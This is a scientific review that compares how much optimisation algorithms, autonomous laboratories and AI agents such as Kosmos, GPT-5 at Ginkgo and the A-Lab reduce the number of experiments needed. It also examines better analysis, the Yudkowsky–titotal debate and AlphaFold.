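The decline happens because the best yield found by random choice keeps improving with more tests. Let F(y) be the share of all possible recipes that yield y or less. After n random tests, the median best yield is the y at which F(y)ⁿ = 1/2. With one test, that is the median yield of all recipes. With ten tests it is the cutoff for the top 7%, with 100 the top 0.7%, and with 1,000 the top 0.07%.

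At first, an algorithm has too little data to do much better than random choice. EF rises once the algorithm has learned roughly where the good recipes are. EF falls later, when the algorithm is close to the best recipe and has little left to gain, while random choice is still improving. In a replay this fall is unavoidable, since both methods would eventually test every entry in the table.

How high EF can go depends on the problem. If a typical recipe yields 30% and the best yields 90%, no algorithm can achieve an EF above 3, even if it finds the best recipe on its first attempt. This limit, the best result divided by the median, is called the problem's contrast. An algorithm can therefore perform well and still have a low EF if most recipes are nearly as good as the best. Peak EFs in the literature range from 1.1 to 23, and the low values include those from two later studies that reused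 Gongora and colleagues' data.

The review team tested these explanations with simulated searches for a single peak in two dimensions. Changing the height of the peak changed the maximum EF but hardly affected when it occurred. Narrower peaks took longer to find, and the number of experiments rose in proportion to the steepness of the slope. Random measurement error slowed the searches further, especially for the narrowest peaks. So the estimate of 10 to 20 experiments per input applies to the fairly smooth problems that researchers have tended to study.

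### Algorithms against chemists

Both of the acceleration factors (AFs) that involve people are 1.3. For one, Nakayama and colleagues simulated the search for the best temperature at which to make a material. Experts needed 13 or 14 trials, while Bayesian optimisation with suitable settings needed ten. The other, from Dave and colleagues' work on battery electrolytes, compares random search with a human. If the entry follows the table's usual order, random search was faster.

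*Bayesian Reaction Optimization as A Tool for Chemical Synthesis* (Shields, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger comparison, an online game in which 50 chemists and engineers tried to find the best conditions for a palladium-catalysed reaction. The players came from the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb and four universities, and ranged from graduate students to faculty. They chose a base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature from 1,728 combinations. The team had already measured every combination in the laboratory, so players saw the real yield of each choice.

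Players could run up to 100 experiments in batches of five, using only what they already knew and what they learned during the game. The algorithm played under the same limits and picked its first five experiments at random. According to *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, the players' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the algorithm's average was ahead by the fifteenth. Its lead became statistically significant after 25 experiments.

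The algorithm was also more consistent, reaching the highest yield in every run. Adesiji and colleagues write that none of the 50 expert players found it, though 28 came within 1% and 32 within 5%.

Part of the algorithm's lead came from continuing after most players had stopped. Most players didn't use all 20 batches, often because they thought they had found the best conditions. Shields and colleagues calculated two bounds on human performance to account for this. The lower bound assumes that players who stopped would never have improved, and the upper bound assumes that they would have reached a 100% yield in the next batch. The algorithm performed significantly better than the lower bound, but not significantly differently from the upper bound. The upper bound is unrealistically generous, and the players' true potential lies somewhere between the two. Still, deciding when to stop is part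 of a chemist's job, so an algorithm that keeps searching could also help a laboratory avoid settling for worse conditions.

The team also started the algorithm from the players' first choices instead of random ones. This improved its early results, but the average differed significantly in only three of the 20 batches (the first, eighth and ninth). Chemists' prior knowledge saved a few experiments here, and the algorithm soon learned enough from random starts to make up for lacking it.

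A referee objected in the *Peer Review File* (2021) that these tests were too easy. The first version of the paper covered only palladium reactions, with fewer than 4,000 combinations each, and the team had measured every combination in the game beforehand. The referee argued that this defeats the purpose of active learning, which is meant for searches too large to run in full. The published version adds campaigns on two other kinds of reaction. Measuring every combination beforehand did allow 50 people and an algorithm to search the same reaction without repeating the experiments.

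### When random choice beats people

The best conditions in the game all used an unconventional ligand. Shields and colleagues suggest that experts may favour ligands that have worked in related reactions, whereas the algorithm had no such bias.

Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) measured this kind of habit in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*. They studied metal oxides that chemists grow as crystals with the help of compounds called amines, and found that 17% of the amines appeared in 79% of the reported materials. To test whether the popular amines work better, the team ran 548 randomly generated experiments. An amine's popularity was uncorrelated with whether the reaction succeeded.

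The team then trained machine-learning models to predict which reactions succeed, and those trained on the smaller random dataset did better than those trained on a larger set of human-chosen reactions. Chemists who keep returning to familiar recipes learn little about the rest of the range, and so do models trained on their data.

This is consistent with the game, in which chemists easily beat random choice at the start. The players wanted one good recipe and knew from experience roughly where to look. Jia and colleagues wanted a model that works across the whole range, and choosing experiments by experience concentrated the data in too few places. Random choice is therefore a weak baseline for optimisation but can be a strong one for training a model, at least for this family of materials.

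### Results in biology

Two biological campaigns aimed to build a good model of the whole range of possible experiments. In *Active machine learning-driven experimentation to determine compound effects on protein patterns* (2016), Naik, Kangas and colleagues studied how 48 compounds change the location of 48 proteins inside cells. An algorithm with no prior knowledge of the compounds or proteins controlled the liquid-handling robots and the microscope. It learned the effects accurately after running 29% of the possible experiments.

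The second campaign used BATCHIE, a system for testing pairs of drugs. Tosh, Tec and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Bayesian active learning platform for scalable combination drug screens*. BATCHIE picks each batch of experiments to be as informative as possible given the earlier results. The team applied it to 206 drugs and a set of childhood cancer cell lines. After the team had run 4% of the 1.4 million possible experiments, the model accurately predicted the effects of combinations it had not been trained on. The team then tested the model's top combinations for Ewing sarcoma, a bone and soft-tissue cancer, and all were effective.

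The figures of 29% and 4% are relative to testing everything, so they correspond to about 3.4 and 25 times fewer experiments. Selection accounts for only part of that reduction, because a model also predicts the results of the experiments that nobody ran. The same model trained on a random 4% might have done nearly as well. To measure how much selection contributes, researchers have to compare a model trained on chosen experiments with one trained on the same number of random ones.

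GeneDisco, a benchmark by Mehrjou, Soleymani and colleagues (2021), makes comparisons of this kind by replaying published experiments in which biologists switched off genes. The results were much weaker. Picking genes at random or for variety compared well with picking those the model was most uncertain about, particularly when batches were small. One would expect this if the data available on each gene are of little use for predicting how it will behave, since the model would then have little to guide its search.

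Later studies of the same kind of problem disagree on whether language models outperform classical methods. Roohani, Lee and colleagues (2024) built BioDiscoveryAgent, in which a language model picks the genes, and reported that it did 21% better on average than Bayesian optimisation methods across six datasets. Gupta and colleagues, who ran the test with shuffled results, found that classical methods, including Gaussian processes, consistently beat the language models. The result of such a comparison can therefore depend on how well researchers set up the Bayesian optimisation baseline.

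### Laboratories directed by language models

Several laboratories now let a language model decide which experiments to run. The largest campaign with published numbers is a collaboration between OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how GPT-5 designed mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. Over six months and six rounds, the laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures. The best one made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe.

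The mixture became about 23% cheaper per litre, and each litre produced 27% more protein. These two changes contributed roughly equally to the saving, and human work may explain a good deal of at least the second. After the third round, staff switched to a different DNA template and improved how they prepared the cell extract that makes the protein. From the fourth round, GPT-5 also had internet access and a copy of the paper describing the rival recipe. Performance jumped in that round, which the team attributes to all of these changes together.

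There is some evidence that GPT-5 contributed useful knowledge of its own. Before it was given the rival recipe, it suggested several cheap ingredients that were important to that recipe's low cost. But Smith and colleagues took the rival's cost and yield from the published paper instead of testing the mixture with the same equipment and improved extract. They also did not report a second method of choosing mixtures. The 40% therefore measures the whole project, including the robots, the staff's improvements and the model.

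The campaign's results also depended heavily on the assay. The team first tested GPT-5's mixtures in plates with 384 small wells, then measured the final cost in larger tubes. Two finalists each made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in the tubes, but in the plates one made 0.72 grams per litre and the other, which had the lowest final cost, made only 0.29.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science and presents autonomous laboratories as the way to remove it. This argument is about throughput, and it would hold even if the language model chose experiments no better than a standard algorithm. The same applies to the report in Sisson's *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (2026) that the A-Lab in Berkeley iterates about 100 times faster than a human researcher.

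At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, King's group has connected language models and automated reasoning to a robotic laboratory for yeast. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system that identifies questions, recommends experiments and evaluates the results. The system does more than most optimisers because it chooses questions as well as experimental conditions. The university's announcement does not compare it with another way of choosing experiments, so there is no estimate there of how many experiments it saves.

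Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, used Google's Co-Scientist, a group of cooperating AI agents, with a semi-automated reactor that grows materials from vapour. They used it to find a safer way to make MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials. The reactor produced a layered material with important structural similarities to the target. TechFeed (2026) reports that people led this part of the work and gave 25 rounds of feedback, and that the team has not yet confirmed the atomic structure. In a separate test, the system produced three semiconductor films at the first attempt. That is impressive, but we can't tell how much it sped up the work without knowing how many attempts a chemist or a standard optimiser would have needed.

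In a smaller study, *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026), language models ran 18 experiments on thin films of lithium cobalt oxide and chose them differently. The agents stated hypotheses about how temperature affects the films, and deliberately tested conditions they predicted would fail as well as ones they predicted would work. They found an abrupt threshold for crystallisation and a narrow range, 650 to 690 °C, in which the films grew best. Testing predicted failures guards against the mistake that made Cang's models miss the narrow peak. However, this was a single campaign, and testing evenly spaced temperatures might also have found the range.

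Controlled comparisons are rare in this area. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) found no earlier real film-deposition campaign in which a language model wrote the recipes and researchers used structural measurements to judge the results against a human-written reference. Comparison with a human-written reference shows only whether the final recipe is better, unless both sides have the same equipment and the same number of attempts.

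A campaign can measure how much its method of choosing experiments adds by using the Robot Scientist's design from 2004, which changed the selection rule and kept the same robot. In a large automated laboratory, this comparison need not take up many of the experiments. Ginkgo's robots filled 480 plates for the GPT-5 campaign. The team could have measured how much GPT-5's choices added by setting aside a few dozen of those plates for a standard optimiser and for random mixtures, with the same ingredients and extract.

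## Learning more from results already in hand

A laboratory that has run its last experiment can still learn more by analysing the results better, which takes no robot time or materials. We can measure the gain in experiments, the same unit as for better selection, by estimating how many more the old analysis would have needed to reach an equally good answer.

### Counting better analysis as extra experiments

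Suppose chemists run one recipe 100 times to estimate its true yield, and the results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The mean of n results has a variance of σ²/n, while the median, the middle result, has a variance of about πσ²/(2n). The mean's variance is therefore about 2/π, or 64%, of the median's, so statisticians say that the median has 64% of the mean's efficiency. The chemists would need about 157 runs for the median to be as precise as the mean of 100.

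Switching from the median to the mean therefore improves accuracy as much as collecting 57% more data. It reduces the typical error by only a fifth, because errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs.

After that switch, no other unbiased formula can give a more precise estimate. By the Cramér–Rao bound, the variance of any unbiased estimate is at least 1/(nI), where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly one result depends on the true value. For normally distributed results, I is 1/σ², so the mean already reaches the bound.

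With messier data, the median can be a better estimate than the mean. If a leaky valve gives 5% of the runs ten times the usual scatter, the mean needs about 3.5 times as many runs as the median to reach the same precision. A chemist who knows which runs leaked can do better than either by discarding them and averaging the rest.

Knowing what causes the scatter in the data can help far more than the choice of formula. If a recorded cause accounts for a share s of the variance, correcting for it is equivalent to collecting 1/(1 − s) times as much data. The chemist who corrected for a drifting temperature sensor learned as much from one run as from three uncorrected ones, so the drift accounted for two thirds of the variance. If it had accounted for 90%, the correction would have been equivalent to collecting ten times as much data.

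These figures compare two estimates of the same quantity. They don't cover discoveries that nobody was looking for, because the old analysis might have missed those no matter how many runs were done.

### What no analysis can add

Information theory sets a more general limit, called the data-processing inequality. Let y be the data and T anything an analyst computes from y alone. Then

I(θ; T) ≤ I(θ; y)

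where I now stands for mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Analysis can keep the information that the data hold about θ or lose some of it, but it can't add any.

Laboratories often lose information when they record results, and nobody can recover it later from the records. Suppose a robot notes only whether each yield passed a cut-off. If the cut-off equals the true average, each note holds 64% as much Fisher information about that average as the measured yield would. If the cut-off is two standard deviations higher, each note holds only 13% as much, and the laboratory needs almost eight times as many runs to estimate the average as precisely as it could from measured yields.

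In other cases, the results never contained the needed information. Even if the chemists with the failing catalyst repeated test B 1,000 times and analysed the results perfectly, clumping and poisoning would still be equally likely causes.

Physicists faced a similar problem after 1887, when Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. They split a beam along two perpendicular paths and compared the travel times, which should have differed if the Earth was moving through the ether. They found no such difference. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes two explanations. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shorten in the direction of travel, which cancels the expected signal. Einstein's special relativity explained the result without an ether. Both theories fit the result, so physicists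 had to use other evidence, or judge which theory was simpler, to choose between them.

The inequality applies to all the data an analyst uses. Correcting for the sensor worked because the calibration logs were a second source of data. Papers from another field can also be such a source.

It also doesn't show how close anyone is to the limit. The number 8,051 completely determines its prime factors, so in Shannon's sense they add no information, but most people would still have to work to find that they are 83 and 97. Scientific data can likewise be enough to answer a question for decades before anyone does the reasoning.

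### The argument from general relativity

How often does this happen? Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about the dangers of superhuman AI, think it happens often. Their online supplement *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Existing observations often contain the answer to a question that people plan to settle with a new test.
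2. People overlook such answers partly because science gives little credit to a theory for explaining data collected before it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this rule a crutch for a civilisation prone to hindsight bias, confirmation bias and cheating.
3. A much better reasoner would not need the crutch and could deduce more from the same data.
4. A shortage of experiments would therefore slow such a reasoner much less than people tend to expect.

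Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In 1919 Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington tested it by photographing stars near the Sun during an eclipse, to measure how much the Sun's gravity bent their light. By then, the theory had explained why Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly rotates by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could account for. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that careful thinkers knew the theory was right before the eclipse, and that waiting for the test did not delay any real progress.

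The eight-year figure for the wait to test Einstein's theory counts from 1911, when he published an earlier prediction from an unfinished version. He completed the theory in 1915, so the wait was really less than four years. The 1911 version predicted half as much bending of light as the completed theory, so anyone who had trusted it without a test would have been wrong about the amount.

Mercury's orbit was already known when Einstein finished general relativity, but it was still strong evidence for the theory because the theory had no adjustable number that he could have tuned to fit it. Old data are weaker evidence for a more flexible theory. They are also weaker evidence when an analyst tries many theories, since about 50 out of 1,000 false hypotheses will pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate. An ideal reasoner would allow for this, but an AI system that tests thousands of ideas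 on one dataset needs new data more than a scientist who tests one idea.

The Mercury example also concerns checking an existing theory. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses the same history to argue that data alone could not have led anyone to Einstein's theory. Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly in Newton's theory of gravity, and astronomers blamed it on an unseen planet they named Vulcan. Zahavy argues that Einstein had to invent an explanation, and that large language models lack the means to do this.

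Another old result supports Yudkowsky and Soares better than Mercury does. All bodies fall at the same rate because gravitational mass equals inertial mass, and according to Zahavy, experimenters had confirmed this equality to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory doesn't explain this equality. Einstein treated it as a clue, available for centuries, that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and he built general relativity on that idea.

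### The falling apple

On the opposing view, even the fastest and best-informed reasoner would have to run experiments to learn details it doesn't know, and its reasoning would mainly help it choose better ones.

The computational physicist who writes as titotal makes a more detailed case against an older claim of Yudkowsky's. In the short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a webcam would have general relativity under consideration by the third frame of a falling apple. titotal gives several reasons to doubt this:

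- Extra frames soon become redundant. Once the first 20 have shown that the apple accelerates steadily, the 21st adds very little.
- Many theories fit. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an enormous mass that the camera can't see.
- The relevant effect is too small. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and a draught-proof enclosure to measure this kind of attraction.

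titotal also shows readers a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that made them included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so no amount of thought could have found either theory in the pictures.

This refutes the idea that the frames would be evidence for general relativity. Yudkowsky made the slightly weaker claim that the theory would be among the hypotheses considered. A superintelligence might well write down Einstein's equations while listing possible laws, but the frames would not favour them over simpler laws.

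The two sides agree on more than you might expect from the examples. titotal accepts that an AI could have worked out the laws of physics far faster than people did from the same experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. They compare this wait to part of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse shortens the trip to 72 minutes, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour.

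Much of their case also depends on doing experiments differently. They suggest faster tests, cheap tests in parallel and devices that run experiments automatically, which all involve throughput or assay choice. Only two items on their list depend mainly on interpretation: realising that old observations already contain the answer, and running many tests at once, then working out the individual results from the combined data. The latter makes sense if the analysis takes fewer resources than running the tests separately.

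People still disagree about how much undiscovered information existing data contain. Three video frames of a falling apple contain almost none about gravity, but the astronomical records available in 1915 contained enough to favour Einstein's theory over Newton's. The amount varies from one archive to another, so a general argument can't settle the disagreement.

### Testing AI on old knowledge

One test is to give an AI only what people knew at some past date and see whether it makes the next discovery. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed this in February 2026, with 1911 as the cut-off and general relativity as the target. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarises a *Nature* report on several attempts.

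One independent researcher trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model mostly failed, producing plausible physical language without working out how the phenomena were related. It did once suggest that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Another team used texts only up to 1930, but their model could answer some questions about the 1950s because some documents were misdated and contained later knowledge.

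These failures are weak evidence about the best current models. Far less text survives from before 1900 than modern models are trained on, and the strongest models can't be tested this way because their training data already contains the answer.

In a cleaner experiment, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model the orbits of simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to 张, the model learned something about the orbits but came up with a different wrong law for each system. A single law had generated all the data, so the model's interpretation fell well short of what the data allowed.

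In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced new abstractions on a small scale instead of searching by brute force. That counts against Zahavy's claim that language models are structurally incapable of inventing new ideas. The result is weaker evidence about unread information in scientific data, because in mathematics the axioms already determine what can be proved.

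### Connecting separate literatures

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986 that published results can contain an unnoticed answer. One group of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. Another reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers lose circulation in the cold, tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump easily. The two groups hardly cited each other. Swanson combined their findings and proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's.

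In 1989 a controlled trial with 32 patients found that fish oil helped people who had Raynaud's on its own, but not those whose symptoms came from another disease. The earlier literature had not made that distinction, and it could not show how large the benefit would be, because an effect can weaken at each step in a chain of causes. Doctors still needed the trial, but Swanson's interpretation of the literature improved the choice of experiment by giving them a reason to run this one before others.

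Swanson looked for pairs of findings in separate literatures, one that A affects B and the other that B affects C, where nobody had linked A to C. A computer can list thousands of such chains, but it is hard to decide which ones are worth testing.

### Kosmos

Language models can now read the papers and analyse the data as well. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Edison Scientific that takes a dataset and a broad objective and works on them for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, it assigns up to ten tasks to agents that either analyse the data or search the literature. It stores their findings in a shared summary, which it uses to set the next tasks. In an average run, the system reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code.

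The team took 102 statements from three reports by Kosmos and asked scientists to check them without seeing the system's code or sources. The scientists found 79.4% of them accurate. The counts below are calculated from the team's published percentages.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

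Synthesis, the step that Swanson's discovery required, can fail because one of its inputs is wrong. If a statement depends on one analysis and one claim from the literature, and errors in the two are independent, both will be right about 70% of the time. The measured accuracy of 58% is lower, which suggests that Kosmos also makes mistakes in combining them. But with only 19 statements, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

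In one test, Kosmos received measurements of brain chemicals from 17 mice, some of which researchers had cooled by activating certain neurons. Kosmos concluded that cooling mainly changes how the brain recycles the building blocks of DNA and RNA. The researchers had reached the same conclusion but had not yet published it. Nine of Kosmos's top 15 chemicals matched theirs.

Kosmos then ruled out the possibility that the brain was making more of these building blocks from scratch. The data couldn't support this conclusion, because they showed only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, and distinguishing recycling from new production requires measuring how fast each is happening. Mitchener and colleagues point out the error themselves. It illustrates the data-processing inequality in practice, and it is easy to miss in a fluent report.

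Kosmos also found a new pattern in an existing dataset on perovskite solar cells, whose quality varies with the surrounding air during production. The original researchers had already studied how temperature, humidity and solvent vapour affect efficiency. Kosmos confirmed that humidity during heating matters most, and found that the cells' current falls steadily as the vapour of one solvent increases. The researchers later validated this trend with their own fit to data from a subset of the cells. Such a check guards against coding errors, but making new cells at chosen vapour levels would better test whether the solvent causes the decline.

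In a third case, Kosmos analysed public genetic data and identified a protein, SOD2, that may reduce heart scarring. Its method treats inherited variants as natural experiments because people receive them at random. People who analysed the same data also chose SOD2. Each analysis flagged 32 proteins, and 31 were the same in both. This agreement shows that Kosmos carried out the analysis competently, but not that the protein protects the heart, because both analyses would share any flaw in the data or the method. Laboratory tests were still under way when the team published.

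Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that its findings from one run would have taken them about six months. The team calculated about four months, allowing 15 minutes to read each paper and two hours for each analysis. Reading accounts for more than half of that time. Both figures estimate researchers' time, not the number of experiments the analysis made unnecessary. The seven discoveries are examples that the team chose to highlight.

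*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) reports that other systems have had findings confirmed in the laboratory, but that evidence for the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". Nobody can yet state a typical gain from AI interpretation that is comparable to the median acceleration factor of 6 for selection algorithms.

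### The A-Lab

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab in Berkeley had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. The lab was fast, but mistakes in interpretation put its results in doubt.

The targets came from computation. The team picked compounds that the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials, predicted to be stable or nearly so, and cross-checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind. The laboratory then worked through these steps for each target:

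1. A machine-learning model trained on published syntheses suggested up to five recipes, based on similar materials. Another model chose the temperature.
2. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace and ground up the product.
3. An instrument measured how the powder scattered X-rays. Each crystal structure produces a characteristic pattern of peaks, and two machine-learning models estimated which structures were present.
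4. Software checked the answer by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible.
5. If the target made up half the product or less, an active-learning algorithm proposed another recipe.

The algorithm used results from failed recipes. Powders usually react two at a time, and the laboratory recorded 88 such reactions. If a new recipe led to intermediates already seen, the algorithm could infer the remaining reactions without a test, which cut the number of candidate recipes for some targets by up to 80%. The algorithm also avoided intermediates that left little energy to drive the final step. For one calcium iron phosphate, a route through a different intermediate raised the yield by about 70%.

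Selection of this kind accounted for only a small part of the reported success. Recipes from the literature-trained models made 35 of the 41 compounds, and active learning added six. The team did not compare the algorithm with a simpler way of choosing further recipes, which might also have produced some of those six. Most of the speed came from the robots, which ran about 21 experiments a day according to Chemistry World, and from the knowledge in published recipes.

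The failures were also informative. Every attempt to make one lanthanum manganese oxide produced a different, well-known compound. Calculations had wrongly rated that compound as highly unstable, and this error in the database made the target look stable. In two other cases, people made the compounds the robots had failed to make by regrinding the failed products and heating them to higher temperatures.

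### The dispute over what the A-Lab had made

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the A-Lab's published diffraction patterns and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They praised the robotics and the choice of recipes but objected to the automated Rietveld analysis, which they called "not yet reliable". Some fits were very poor, and some patterns matched known compounds, or mixtures of them, better than they matched the target.

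The most common problem was disorder. The calculations assume that each element in a crystal has its own fixed positions, but in real crystals, two similar metals often share the same positions at random. Many of these disordered versions were already known, and Leeman and colleagues judged that they probably accounted for two thirds of the claimed successes.

An ordered crystal usually produces extra peaks or peaks of different heights. If the two metals scatter X-rays almost equally, the patterns may be impossible to tell apart. More generally, different structures can produce identical powder patterns, so even a perfect fit doesn't prove that the structure is right.

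A good fit can be weak evidence that the target was made. Suppose the ordered target and its disordered relative are equally likely beforehand, and the software reports a good fit 90% of the time when the sample is the target and 80% of the time when it is the disordered relative (the numbers are invented). A good fit then raises the probability of the target from 50% to only 53%. Software that checks only the target's fit will usually report success whichever of the two is present, so it should also check how well the pattern fits known materials.

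Szymanski and colleagues later went through the patterns by hand. In their *Author Correction*, they confirmed 36 successes and reclassified four as inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone. They removed another compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The corrected paper is now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

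| | First published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Targets attempted | 58 | 57 |
| Compounds made | 41 | 36 |
| From literature-trained recipes | 35 | 30 |
| Added by active learning | 6 | 6 |
| Recipes tested | 355 | 353 |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% | 30% |

Some disagreements remain after the correction. Szymanski and colleagues report that each of the 36 patterns fits satisfactorily only if the target is included, whereas Leeman and colleagues had argued that known materials explain many of the patterns better. The two groups differ partly over what counts as success, since the corrected paper includes a partly disordered version of the target. By that standard, the A-Lab is good at making a requested compound. A chemist who wants compounds that nobody has made before needs stronger evidence than a fit to a powder pattern.

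The first paper reported that the laboratory made about 2.4 new materials a day, while critics concluded that the same syntheses had produced none. Both sides reached their later conclusions by re-examining the existing diffraction patterns, without repeating the syntheses. Four compounds remained inconclusive after this re-examination, and identifying what the robots had made in those cases would take a different kind of measurement.

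## Models that predict results, and what protein structure prediction replaced

A laboratory that accepts a model's estimate instead of measuring loses a chance to catch mistakes. Researchers found a database error involving lanthanum manganese oxide, for example, because the A-Lab's robots tried to make the compound and failed.

### When to accept a prediction

Skipping a measurement makes sense only if the expected loss from error is smaller than the time and money saved, and the case lies inside the model's domain of validity. This domain is the range of cases in which researchers know the model predicts well.

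Let c be the cost of the measurement, q the probability that the prediction is wrong enough to change what the laboratory does next, and L the loss if it acts on a wrong prediction. If the measurement itself is reliable, the laboratory should skip it when

q × L < c

Suppose testing a catalyst recipe costs chemists $300, and 5% of a model's yield estimates are badly wrong. If the chemists are still screening recipes, a bad estimate might cost them $2,000 in wasted work. The expected cost of error is then $100, so they should accept the estimate. If they are about to fill a factory reactor and a mistake would cost $1 million, the same 5% error rate gives an expected cost of $50,000, so they should run the test.

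The second condition matters because chemists can calculate the 5% error rate only from recipes that they have both predicted and measured. If all of those recipes contained nickel, the error rate for cobalt recipes could be 5% or 50%. The model will still produce estimates for cobalt recipes, and they may look just as precise as those for nickel.

Replacing an experiment is the most demanding use of a prediction. Researchers also use predictions in two ways that keep the experiment and need less accuracy:

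- To rank candidates, the laboratory predicts many results and measures the most promising few. The model only has to rank better than the chemists would without it.
- To help carry out an experiment, the laboratory uses the prediction as a first guess when it sets up the work or analyses the data. The data can then show where the guess was wrong.

### Combining many predictions with a few measurements

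Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for drawing conclusions from a large set of predictions and a small set of measurements. Suppose the chemists want to know the average yield of a library of 100,000 recipes. They have a prediction for every recipe, and they measure 100 recipes picked at random. Their estimate is

average prediction for all 100,000 + average of (measured − predicted) for the 100

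If the predictions average 55%, and the 100 measured yields average 3 points lower than their predictions, the estimate is 52%. The measurements remove the model's bias, even if the chemists don't know what causes it.

The precision depends on how much the model's errors vary. Suppose yields in the library have a standard deviation of 20 points and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. The 100 measurements alone would give the average with a standard error of 20/√100, or 2 points. Combining them with the predictions would reduce the standard error to 5/√100, or 0.5 points. The chemists would need 1,600 measurements to get that precision without the model.

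A bad model could make the estimate worse, but analysts can prevent this by giving the predictions less weight when they match the measurements poorly. With the best weight, n measurements give an estimate as precise as about n/(1 − r²) measurements would without predictions, where r is the correlation between predictions and measurements. Each measurement then counts as about five when r is 0.9, but only 1.3 when r is 0.5. The same formula applies when correcting for a recorded cause of scatter, because a prediction with correlation r accounts for a share r² of the variance.

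The conclusion is valid even if the model is poor, as long as the measured recipes are a random sample of the library. If the chemists measured only the recipes that were easy to make, the correction might not apply to the rest. The method works for averages and similar summaries, but it can't be used to check whether a single prediction, such as the one for recipe 417, is right.

### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

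Protein structure prediction is the best-known use of a model to estimate the results of expensive experiments. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply from DNA, but according to Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, measuring the shape can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, researchers have deposited the structures of about 130,000 different proteins in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, while sequence databases contain hundreds of millions of proteins.

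A computer can't find a protein's shape by trying every possible one. The biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that a protein of only 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. At 10¹³ shapes a second, the search would take 10³⁴ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe.

AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, narrows the search with evidence from evolution. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe how it works:

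1. Software searches databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines up their sequences. It can also look for known structures of similar proteins to use as templates.
2. A neural network builds two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the chain. The other has an entry for every pair of positions, which describes how the two are related in space.
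3. The network updates each table repeatedly with information from the other. It handles pairs in triangles, because distances have to be consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C.
4. A second part of the network starts with all the amino acids at a single point, then moves and rotates each one into place. It may break the chain temporarily, which lets it adjust every part of the protein at once.
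5. The network runs the result through the same steps again to refine it. It also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100.

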